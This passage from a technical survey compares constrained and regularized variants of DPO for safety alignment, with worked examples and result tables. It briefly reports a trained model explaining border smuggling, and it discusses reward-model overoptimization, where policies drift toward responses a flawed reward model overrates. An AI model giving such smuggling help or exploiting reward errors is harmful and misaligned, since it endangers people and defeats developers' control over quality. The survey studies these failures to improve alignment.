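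Step 2 breaks the first assumption because it always labels the response with the higher net reward as preferred. In the three-response example, A wins every comparison when λ is below 1, and B wins every comparison when λ is above 1. A policy that fits those labels perfectly produces only A or only B, so its average cost is 1 or 0, and no λ gives an average cost of 0.1. Azar and colleagues found this problem with one label per pair.

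The problem is less severe with a real dataset. A pair whose more helpful response is also more harmful changes its label when λ passes the ratio of the reward gap to the cost gap. This ratio varies between pairs, so the labels change gradually as λ rises. Training also stops long before the policy reaches the extremes, though the final cost then depends on the length of training as well as on λ. Liu and colleagues say they simplified the labelling to save computation. A larger dataset would require more computation, but drawing a random label for an existing pair requires almost none.

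They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on the BeaverTails dataset. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and compared the results with those of Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Reported spread of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
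| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The version with λ = 0.4 meets the cost limit and has a much higher reward than Beaver-v1. But Beaver-v1's cost is far below the limit, so the two models trade off reward and cost differently. The version with λ = 1 is a fairer comparison because its cost is only slightly higher than Beaver-v1's. Its reward is 2.5 points higher.

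Even so, the comparison is weak evidence about the training method, because Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, an older and weaker base. The same reward and cost models labelled C-DPO's training data and scored the responses, so the scores can't reflect harm that the cost model misses.

The results also show that a limit on average cost guarantees little about individual responses. If the reported spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the responses at λ = 0.4 score above zero, where the cost model classes them as unsafe. The figure would be about 22% at λ = 1 and 13% for Beaver-v1. In one published example, the λ = 0.4 model described how to smuggle goods across a border when asked, while the λ = 1 model mostly discussed licences and customs clearance. Beaver-v1 also described how to smuggle, despite its lower average cost.

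### SACPO: train for helpfulness, then for safety

Wachi and colleagues need neither a reward model nor a cost model. Their method relies on the fact that the best policy for r − λc splits into two factors:

π_ref exp((r − λc)/β) = [π_ref exp(r/β)] × exp(−λc/β).

Up to a normalising constant, the bracket is π_r, the best policy for reward alone. The right-hand side therefore has the form of the usual solution, with π_r as the reference policy, −c as the reward and β/λ as the weight on KL. This leads to two training runs:

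1. Run DPO on helpfulness comparisons, with reference π_ref and weight β, to get π_r.
2. Run DPO on safety comparisons, with reference π_r and weight β/λ.

If y_s is the safer response in a pair and y_h the more harmful one, the second loss is

−log σ((β/λ)[log(π(y_s)/π_r(y_s)) − log(π(y_h)/π_r(y_h))]).

In the three-response example, the first run gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With λ = 2.88, the second run multiplies A's probability by e^(−2.88) = 0.056 and rescales all three. The result is 0.100, 0.658 and 0.242, the same policy that dual ascent found.

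The two datasets don't have to share prompts or a format. For example, one run can use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. A developer can also check the model between the two runs. In theory the order of the runs doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. Wachi and colleagues point out that the split works only for the reverse KL, whose solution is an exponential. It therefore fails for the other divergences that f-DPO allows.

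### Choosing λ by hand or by merging

SACPO has no method for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues argue that judging a language model's outputs is too noisy, and retraining too compute-intensive, to keep adjusting λ during training. Instead, they tried a wide range of values of β/λ.

A variant called P-SACPO runs the second stage only once, with a λ that is deliberately too large, and then averages the weights of the resulting model with those of π_r. The safer model contributes a share q of the average. Changing q requires no training, so a developer can try many settings with little compute.

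There is some reason to expect this to work. Suppose averaging the weights had the same effect as averaging the two models' log-probabilities. With λ_max as the multiplier for the safer model, the merged policy would be proportional to

π_ref exp((r − qλ_max c)/β),

which is the best policy for a multiplier of qλ_max. In the three-response example with λ_max = 10, a share of q = 0.288 would give exactly the required 2.88. If merging averaged the probabilities themselves, reaching the same policy would take q = 0.85. A neural network's outputs don't depend on its weights in either of these simple ways, so q alone doesn't determine λ. The developer still has to sample from each merged model and measure its cost.

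### What SACPO guarantees and how it performed

Wachi and colleagues bound how much reward SACPO loses and how far it violates the safety limit. They assume that reward and safety are linear functions of known features of the prompt and response, and that at least one policy satisfies the limit by a positive margin. The bound on violations also requires the final policy to meet the limit according to a safety function estimated from the data.

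Both bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the errors in the estimated functions and in λ. The error in λ adds (2/β)|λ* − λ|B to the exponent, where λ* is the correct multiplier and B limits the size of the linear functions' weights. With β = 0.1, B = 1 and a λ that is off by 0.5, the factor is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Du and colleagues criticise the theorem because the error in λ can be unbounded. This is a little unfair, since Wachi and colleagues bound λ*. For any policy that satisfies the limit by some margin, λ* is at most the policy's shortfall in the objective, relative to the best permitted policy, divided by that margin. In the three-response example, a policy that never gives A has a shortfall of 0.39 and a margin of 0.1, so λ* is at most about 3.9. The more serious weakness is that nothing in SACPO brings λ closer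 to λ* as the data grow.

The experiments used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and the same reproduced Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts that invite harmful answers. Wachi and colleagues used separate sets because safer models also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings on harmful prompts.

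Models trained with DPO in both stages beat the Safe RLHF models on both measures, as did models trained with KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety. They did so even though later Safe RLHF models had more and better training data. DPO followed by KTO did much worse, and Wachi and colleagues guessed that KTO is poorly suited to safety training. Reversing the order of the stages usually made little difference, but it produced a noticeable gap when β/λ was 0.01 in the second stage, so real training doesn't fully follow the theory.

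This is better evidence than C-DPO's, because the compared models share a starting point and the judge played no part in training. Its main weakness is the small number of prompts, since a win rate of 80% on 83 prompts has a margin of error of about nine points. The experiments also set no numerical limit on harm, so they test the trade-off between helpfulness and safety but not whether SACPO can meet a constraint.

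### MoCAN: find λ before training

Huang and colleagues avoid both repeated training and guesswork. The previous section gave a function g(λ) for one prompt whose minimum is the correct multiplier. Averaged over prompts, and written with costs, it is

D(λ) = β E_x log E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd.

The inner average is taken over responses from the reference policy, which already exists, so D can be estimated and minimised before any policy has been trained.

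For each prompt, MoCAN samples responses y₁, …, y_n from π_ref and weights each in proportion to exp((r(y_i) − λc(y_i))/β), with the weights scaled to sum to one. The weighted average of the costs estimates the expected cost of the best policy for that λ. With one sample each of A, B and C, the weights at λ = 2 are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, so the estimated cost is 0.212. This is above the limit of 0.1, so λ rises until the estimate falls to 0.1, at λ = 2.88.

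The whole method has four steps:

1. Sample responses from π_ref and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. Find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises D, using the weighted averages.
3. Label pairs at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for r − λc.
4. Run DPO once.

Step 2 is quick because it adjusts only one number per constraint and D is convex. The same scores also work for different limits and values of β. Unlike C-DPO's labelling, step 3 follows the probabilities that the DPO derivation requires.

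Too few samples make λ too large. Suppose MoCAN drew only two responses per prompt in the three-response example. For one prompt in nine, both would be A, and no weighting could then lower the estimated cost below 1. The overall estimate could never fall below 0.11, so with a limit of 0.1, λ would rise forever. With three responses per prompt, λ would settle at about 3.76. The trained policy would then give A 4.4% of the time instead of the 10% the limit allows, which would make it less helpful than it could be.

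Huang and colleagues saw the same bias in practice. They overestimated λ with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict limits, whereas about 600 prompts were enough. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Even 128 can be too few when β is small. At β = 0.1, a difference of 1 in net reward makes one response count 22,000 times as much as another, so the estimate for a prompt may depend mainly on one or two samples. The method also can't represent a policy more than log 128 = 4.85 nats away from the 128 samples, whatever weights it gives them.

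### PeCAN: replace the reward and cost models with policies

PeCAN applies the same idea when a developer has only comparisons. It trains one policy for helpfulness and another for safety, both with DPO. Their implicit rewards, β log(π/π_ref), replace the reward and cost models. After finding λ, PeCAN relabels the pairs and trains a third policy on them with DPO.

An implicit reward leaves out the term β log Z(x), so its zero point is arbitrary. In the three-response example, DPO on safety comparisons would assign an implicit cost of 0.763 to A and −0.237 to B and C, each 0.237 too low. A limit of 0.1 on the implicit cost would therefore allow A 33.7% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

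Huang and colleagues solve this by limiting the cost relative to the reference policy. The reference has an average cost of 0.333 in the example, so the equivalent limit requires training to lower the average by at least 0.233. Shifting all the costs for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change that difference. A developer can therefore require an improvement without safety labels that set the zero point, but must know how harmful the reference policy is to work out the absolute level of harm after training.

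### How well the calculated λ works

Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the reward and cost models cause proportionally small losses in reward and small violations of the limits. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every limit by a margin, and that the truly best policy also meets the limits according to the imperfect cost model. Du and colleagues object that the second assumption is hard to verify, since nobody knows the best policy.

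The theorem is also weaker for policies far from the reference. The cost model's error is averaged over the reference policy's responses, but the new policy may favour the responses on which the model is least accurate. The theorem therefore multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how much more likely the new policy makes its favoured responses than the reference does. For a policy 6 nats from the reference, that factor is at least 15.

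The experiments started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B model and used about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Huang and colleagues chose eight required improvements in safety, from −1.4 to 5.4, then calculated λ and trained a policy for each. The measured improvements closely matched the predictions, and the policies nearly met their constraints.

This is the most direct test of a stated limit among these DPO-style methods. It supports the claim that samples from the reference policy can be used to predict the average cost of a policy before DPO trains it. But λ, the training labels and the final measurements all came from the same cost model, so the test shows control over that model's scores but not over harm.

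Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to evaluate the models separately, on the same two groups of prompts as Wachi and colleagues. MoCAN gave the best safety at any given level of helpfulness among the methods tested, which included DPO and Beaver-v1. PeCAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the two preliminary policies, whose log-probabilities were poor measures of helpfulness and safety. Neither comparison included the later Safe RLHF models.

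### PD-DPO: a familiar loss with a rule for λ

Du and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy at a given λ and solve it for the cost:

c(y) = (1/λ)[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log Z].

Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that annotators find y_h more harmful than y_s depends on c(y_h) − c(y_s). The term with Z cancels in that difference, but the rewards remain, and Du and colleagues don't want to train a reward model. Like SACPO, they run DPO on helpfulness comparisons first and use the result, π_r, to supply the reward difference. The probability becomes

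σ((β/λ)[log(π_r(y_h)/π(y_h)) − log(π_r(y_s)/π(y_s))]).

π_ref has dropped out, because it appears once in the reward and once in the policy's own log-ratio. Taking the negative logarithm gives exactly the loss from SACPO's second stage. Du and colleagues present their "rearranged Lagrangian DPO objective" as new, but for a fixed λ the two methods minimise the same function.

PD-DPO's real addition is its treatment of λ. In the theoretical version, each round has three steps:

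1. Train a policy with the loss above for the current λ.
2. Sample responses from that policy and ask several people whether each one is safe. Convert the share of "unsafe" answers into a cost with the inverse of σ, and average over the responses.
3. Add a multiple of that average to λ, keeping λ between 0 and a fixed maximum. The limit on average cost is 0.

The conversion in step 2 needs many labels per response, because if everyone agrees, the share of "unsafe" labels is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an infinite cost. A response with a true cost of −3 has a 4.7% chance of an "unsafe" label from each person, so ten people would all label it safe about 60% of the time.

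Du and colleagues prove that the loss in objective value and the violation of the limit both approach zero as the numbers of rounds, labels and comparisons grow. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, the existence of a policy that meets the limit by some margin, and a known upper bound for setting the maximum λ. The comparisons must also represent the relevant responses well. Another version of the algorithm removes this requirement on the comparisons by collecting new ones during training and encouraging the policy to try unfamiliar responses.

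Both theorems treat every combination of prompt and response as a separate unknown, and the error bounds grow with the number of combinations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses to a single prompt, so no dataset could make these bounds informative for a language model. In addition, the guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, not to the final policy.

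### PD-DPO in practice

Du and colleagues didn't test their algorithm as stated, because collecting human labels in every round is expensive. Most of their experiments fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another version, PD-DPO-adaLag, starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and updates λ for 20 steps. These updates use a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so this version depends on that model in addition to the two it trains.

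The PD-DPO experiments used the reproduced Alpaca-7B model and PKU-SafeRLHF, and scored responses with Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. PD-DPO with a fixed λ did better than SACPO and about as well as P-SACPO. The advantage over SACPO can't come from the loss, because the SACPO model in the comparison used β/λ = 0.025, the same ratio as PD-DPO with β = 0.1 and λ = 4. The remaining differences include the learning rate, the batch size and the starting point, since PD-DPO trains its final policy from the original fine-tuned model.

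Du and colleagues report that updating λ improved the model substantially in less than an hour. Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with that. The table gives scores from the same reward and cost models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. Higher is better in both columns.

| Version | Harmlessness (negative cost) | Helpfulness (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| adaLag, limit 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
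| adaLag, limit 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| adaLag, limit 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| adaLag, limit 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Du and colleagues chose the limit of 1.495 for its good trade-off, yet in this table it is far worse on both measures than fixing λ at 3. Raising the limit by only 0.005 raises helpfulness by 5.7 points, which suggests an unstable procedure or a lot of noise. Tuning the limit to three decimal places based on the results also brings back the trial and error that a multiplier should remove, because the developer now has to search for a limit instead of a penalty weight.

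Another experiment suggests that the helpfulness stage contributes little. With λ = 3, training π_r on 1% of the helpfulness comparisons (about 270 pairs) lowered the final helpfulness score from 0.14 to −0.69 and raised harmlessness from 10.60 to 12.12. The drop in helpfulness is small for a hundredfold reduction in data, at least by this reward model's scores, though Du and colleagues take it as evidence that a good π_r matters.

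The comparison with Safe RLHF used Beaver-v3, the product of all three training rounds. PD-DPO beat it on prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models, but the scores measured helpfulness and harm, not truthfulness. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Beaver-v3 outperformed every version of PD-DPO, both under the reward and cost models and in GPT-4's ratings.

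Beaver-v3 also had two extra rounds of newly collected data, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the difference. Its training took far more hardware, since Safe RLHF used eight 80 GB GPUs while PD-DPO with a fixed λ ran on a single 96 GB GPU.

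## DPO's KL penalty outside the training data (from mid-2024)

RLHF's KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates, while DPO's applies only to the responses in its dataset. In mid-2024, researchers began to study how much this difference matters.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.495 each and y₃ 0.01. If a developer samples pairs from the reference policy, only about 2% of them contain y₃, so a small dataset may compare only y₁ and y₂. If annotators prefer y₁ in 80% of those comparisons and β = 1, any policy that makes y₁ four times as likely as y₂ minimises the DPO loss.

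| Policy | Probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | DPO loss | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| P | 0.792, 0.198, 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.19 nats |
| Q | 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.500 | 3.84 nats |

P and Q both fit the labels perfectly, but nine in ten of Q's responses are y₃, which no annotator has seen.

A reward model trained on the same pairs has no information about y₃ either, but RLHF has to score y₃ before favouring it. If the reward model scores y₁ at 1.39 and y₂ at 0, y₃ must score 7.7 for RLHF to give it a probability of 0.90. If the developer clips all scores at 2, the probability of y₃ is at most 0.029, and the KL is at most 0.20 nats.

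### Global and local coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this difference in terms of coverage, which they measure by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a constant C_glo for every policy, prompt and response. In the example, C_glo is 100 because a policy could always answer with y₃. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

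Suppose DPO and RLHF both learn rewards with a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses. The theorems bound how far each method falls short of the best value of the shared objective:

- DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times C_glo√ε.
- RLHF's shortfall is at most a constant times C_loc√ε, where C_loc is the local bound for policies with a KL of up to 2R/β, and R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

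C_loc is never larger than C_glo, so RLHF's guarantee is at least as good as DPO's. The KL limit of 2R/β follows from a comparison with the reference policy, whose KL is zero. To do at least as well as the reference policy on the objective, a policy π must gain at least β KL(π‖π_ref) in reward, and it can't gain more than 2R.

This limit is loose. With scores between −2 and 2 and β = 1, it allows 4 nats, which even Q satisfies. With β = 0.1, it allows 40 nats.

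Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference policy never produces y₃, and the DPO policy's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε. This multiplies the optimal probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by exp(−√ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to y₃. If √ε = 0.1, y₃ gets a probability of 0.095 at β = 1 and 0.63 at β = 0.1. Any positive probability on y₃ makes the KL infinite, so the objective is minus infinity. A similar construction works for IPO.

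Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so in practice the counterexample's KL would be large but finite, like Q's. Some definitions of DPO also exclude policies that produce responses the reference never does, which rules out the counterexample but not Q.

RLHF fails on the same counterexample if the reward model can give y₃ an unlimited score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are bounded, since developers routinely clip or normalise them. They don't assume the same for DPO, whose implicit rewards have no natural cap. If a developer could discard every policy with a KL above 2R/β before running DPO, DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF. DPO's guarantee is therefore weaker because nothing limits how far the policy can drift from the reference policy, and a separate reward model is only one way to set that limit.

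Neither guarantee gives a useful numerical bound for a language model. C_glo is at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10⁴⁵ for ten-token responses. C_loc can also be huge, because the probability ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL is modest, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

### HyPO: a KL penalty on the policy's own responses

Nobody can filter the policies of a neural network in advance, so Song and colleagues add a second KL term to DPO. Each step of their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), works as follows:

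1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs.
2. Generate responses to some prompts with the current policy.
3. Estimate KL(π‖π_ref) from those responses, and update the policy to lower the DPO loss plus a fixed weight times the KL.

The generated responses need no labels and no reward model. The KL estimate works like k1 in the reward, so its gradient is correct. In the example, even a tiny weight is enough to settle the choice between P and Q. Among policies that give y₁ four times as often as y₂, the one with the lowest KL gives y₃ a probability of 0.012.

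Song and colleagues derive HyPO's extra term from the constraint KL ≤ 2R/β, but they set its weight by hand because they don't know R. HyPO therefore penalises drift without setting an upper limit on it.

They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
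| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

HyPO reduced the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The improvement in win rate is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. But PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO in earlier experiments with a similar set-up.

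HyPO's policies still moved far from the reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 49 nats is at least 0.92 nats per token, compared with 0.25 to 0.42 in the KL targets of Ziegler and colleagues. The table has only one DPO setting per model. A larger β would have lowered DPO's KL too, so the results don't show how much of HyPO's gain comes from sampling and how much from a stronger penalty.

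DPO training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. Averages over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks barely differed.

### How quality changed as DPO drifted

The theorems show that policies like Q can have a low DPO loss, but not that training finds them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives some evidence that it does. The paper compares DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once βh reaches 1. Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and each method was run with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

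For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a small β often reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest at a given β and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. This fits Azar and colleagues' argument that a finite target for h keeps the penalty effective.

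The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning results also fits these win rates. But a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL fits about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow that exact curve.

A developer can't detect the decline from DPO's training statistics, because neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted its win rate. Adding Park and colleagues' length penalty changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation.

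A smaller experiment directly examined where the probability went. The researchers trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions at each of several steps, using a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs moved it to different sequences, as expected when many policies have the same loss. Because one preference pair is extremely little data, the experiment shows that training can end at a policy like Q but not how often it does in a language model.

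The paper also found the rise and fall with Gemma-2-2B and Anthropic's dialogue data. Song and colleagues separately trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for five epochs and found that DPO drifted further than HyPO. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and larger models did better within the range tested, so the same curves may not apply to current systems.

### An accurate penalty with an inaccurate reward

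Sampling from the policy enforces the KL term, but the reward model can still score unfamiliar responses wrongly. Suppose that y₃ in the example is bad, with a true reward of −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 6. With β = 1, RLHF gives the three responses probabilities of 0.304, 0.076 and 0.620. This policy has a KL of 2.27 nats and is the best trade-off between reward and KL for those scores, but the average true reward falls from 0.67 under the reference policy to −0.82.

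Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given KL, a KL penalty produced no measurable gain in true quality. Song and colleagues' result therefore concerns how well each method maximises the shared objective when the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's responses and its scores are bounded. It supports the claim that RLHF controls drift better, but it is evidence about quality only under those conditions.

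### χPO: a heavier penalty on large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed MoCAN, argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL itself is too weak. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R_max/β), so a single wrong reward can dominate the policy.

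Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. With u = π/π_ref, the combined penalty has f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its derivative is

f′(u) = u + log u.

The log u term makes DPO's inversion possible, which a chi-squared penalty alone does not, and any positive weight on it is enough. χPO then replaces log u with u + log u in the DPO loss:

−log σ(β[u_w + log u_w] − β[u_l + log u_l]).

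It also clips the difference inside σ to a range of ±2R_max.

For large u, the new expression grows in proportion to u rather than to log u. This caps the best policy's ratio at 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11, compared with about 22,000 under KL alone.

An example from Huang and colleagues with four responses and two candidate reward functions shows the effect. The reference policy gives a safe choice, a₀, half the time, and a₁ and a₂ once in 2,000 times each. Both reward functions give a₀ a reward of 0.5. The true one gives a₁ a reward of 1 and a₂ a reward of 0, while the false one swaps those two rewards. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 pairs contains neither a₁ nor a₂, so the data fit both functions equally well.

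If training picks the false function, DPO with β = 0.05 chooses the worthless a₂ 96% of the time. χPO chooses it 0.5% of the time and almost always chooses a₀. RLHF with the same reward model and β would make the same mistake as DPO, however accurately it measured the KL. Raising β to 0.1 lowers DPO's rate of choosing a₂ to 13%, but a larger β also makes less use of correct rewards. In a more complicated example in the paper, DPO fails at every β.

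### What χPO's guarantee covers

The guarantee compares χPO with any policy π′ that a developer might have wanted instead. Define the coverage of π′ as the average of π′(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over its own responses. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, this is 2.02 for a policy that always gives y₁ and 100 for one that always gives y₃. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

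V e^(2R_max) √(coverage of π′ × log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and V limits the range of the implicit rewards.

This is a single-policy guarantee because only the coverage of π′ matters. To compete with the policy that always gives y₁, χPO needs data in proportion to 2.02. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy, so DPO needs data in proportion to 100. The reference policy has a coverage of 1, so χPO should never do much worse than the model it started from.

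The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that, for every policy training can reach, the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most V. The table shows how much probability a policy can give y₃, with β = 1, while perfectly fitting the labels on y₁ and y₂.

| Loss | No limit on implicit rewards | Implicit rewards within 4 of each other |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Almost 1 | 0.18 |
| χPO | Almost 1 | 0.03 |

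Without the limit, χPO has the same problem as DPO. A policy with probabilities of 0.663, 0.327 and 0.01 has the same χPO loss as one with 0.078, 0.022 and 0.90. The clip inside the loss doesn't help, because it applies only to responses in the dataset.

Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild. The best policy under their penalty satisfies it automatically, so in principle a developer could exclude every policy that doesn't. The corresponding cap for DPO would allow much larger ratios, as the table shows. But excluding policies in advance is as impractical here as for HyPO, and the χPO loss does nothing to keep a neural network within the cap on responses it hasn't seen.

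The formula doesn't give a usable number either. With R_max = 5, the factor e^(2R_max) is about 22,000. The best β depends on the coverage of π′ and on true rewards, which nobody knows. A β chosen without that knowledge still gives a guarantee, but the bound grows with the coverage rather than its square root.

### C-3DPO: fix the pair's probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns, because the DPO loss fixes only the odds between the two responses in a pair. They add a second equation,

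g(π(y_w)) + g(π(y_l)) = g(π_ref(y_w)) + g(π_ref(y_l)),

where g is any steadily increasing or decreasing function. They prove that the preferred response must then end up more likely than under the reference, and the rejected one less likely.

With g(x) = x, the pair's total probability stays the same. In the example, the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ must add up to 0.99, and P is the only policy that also fits the labels.

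The result is this simple because the pair covers all but one response. Suppose instead that the reference gives four responses probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.01, and the data again compare only the first two. The policies (0.40, 0.10, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.50) both meet the condition, but the first has a KL of 0.10 nats and the second 2.05 nats. In a language model, any two responses have a tiny share of the total probability, so the condition puts almost no limit on the KL.

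Asadi and colleagues also suggest g = log, which is convenient because DPO already computes the log-probabilities. This choice keeps the product of the two probabilities fixed, which can be impossible when the responses are likely. In the three-response example, y₁ would need a probability of 0.99 and y₂ a probability of 0.2475, which add up to more than 1. Whole responses from a language model have low enough probabilities that this shouldn't matter.

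In training, they turn the condition into a penalty by adding the size of any violation, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the loss, so the proof doesn't cover the trained model. They report better MT-Bench results than DPO on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but MT-Bench measures the quality of answers, not drift.

It's also unclear that the preferred response should always become more likely. Song and colleagues describe a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in two features, with three responses at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and equal reference probabilities. If annotators prefer the middle response to the first by a reward gap of 1, DPO with β = 1 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Both responses in the data become less likely, and most of the probability moves to a response that annotators never saw. If that response is the best one, the developer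 wants this shift, and C-3DPO would prevent it.

The experiments with Pythia models support this. Win rates at first improved as preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after the probability of those responses had dropped further. A falling probability for the preferred response is therefore a poor test of whether DPO has gone wrong.

### LatentCP-DPO: uncertainty about the labels

A more recent method tries to quantify how uncertain the preferences are. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, use conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. For pairwise comparisons, the method has four steps:

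1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on some of the labelled pairs.
2. On other labelled pairs, record how unlikely the pilot policy considered each true label, and choose a threshold that at least a share 1 − γ of new labels should meet.
3. For each new, unlabelled pair, list the labels that meet the threshold. If there is only one, assume that annotators would choose it with a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is a second error rate, larger than γ.
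4. Train the final policy on the unlabelled pairs, using the worst preference rate consistent with these assumptions.

With α = 0.30 and γ = 0.03, a pair with one plausible label has a target preference rate of 90%, so h has a finite target of 2.2/β. If both labels are plausible, the target for h is zero. Like IPO, the method stops DPO from increasing h without limit. The paper's main language-model experiments, on rankings of six responses, use error rates of α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20. With those rates, the target in the pairwise version would be h = 0 for every pair, and the model would learn no preferences.

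The paper proves a finite-sample bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best value of the shared objective. This shortfall equals β KL(π‖π*), so the bound limits the distance to the best policy π*, not to the reference. It has the form

(constant × K/(2β)) × (approximation error + conformal error + estimation error).

The estimation error shrinks as the number of unlabelled pairs grows, but the conformal error doesn't, because it includes a (γ/α)² term, which is 0.44 for the settings used with rankings. Liu and colleagues prove separately that some bias can remain however many unlabelled pairs the method uses.

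K is the larger obstacle. It measures how much larger reward errors can be on the responses that policies give than on the training pairs. In the three-response example, Q has no error on pairs of y₁ and y₂ but a large error on y₃, so K is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. If the pairs came from the reference policy, and y₃ were really as good as y₂, K would be at least 45. For a language model it could be far larger, and calculating it requires the true rewards. The bound therefore shows which errors matter, but a developer can't use it to certify a trained model.

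The guarantee for the sets themselves is more practical. If Bradley-Terry holds and new pairs resemble the calibration pairs, the true reward differences fall outside the sets at most a fraction α of the time. This guarantee is an average over pairs and doesn't cover responses unlike those in the calibration data.

On Qwen3-8B, the final policy ranked 66.6% of response pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. Its conformal sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average. Both gains are small and concern the ranking of existing responses, whereas the problem with Q is what it generates.

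### Online DPO: label what the policy now produces

Online or iterative DPO addresses the missing data directly. The developer samples pairs from the current policy, asks people or another model to label them, trains on them with DPO, and repeats.

If training has reached Q, new pairs sampled from Q soon expose the problem, because about 18% of them compare y₃ with another response, against 2% of pairs sampled from the reference. Q's implicit reward for y₃ is 6.3 higher than for y₁, so each label that prefers y₁ to y₃ adds 6.3 to the loss. Further training will then reduce y₃'s probability if annotators dislike it, but the policy can keep it if they like it. HyPO's samples are unlabelled, so they show only that y₃ is rare under the reference, not whether annotators like it.

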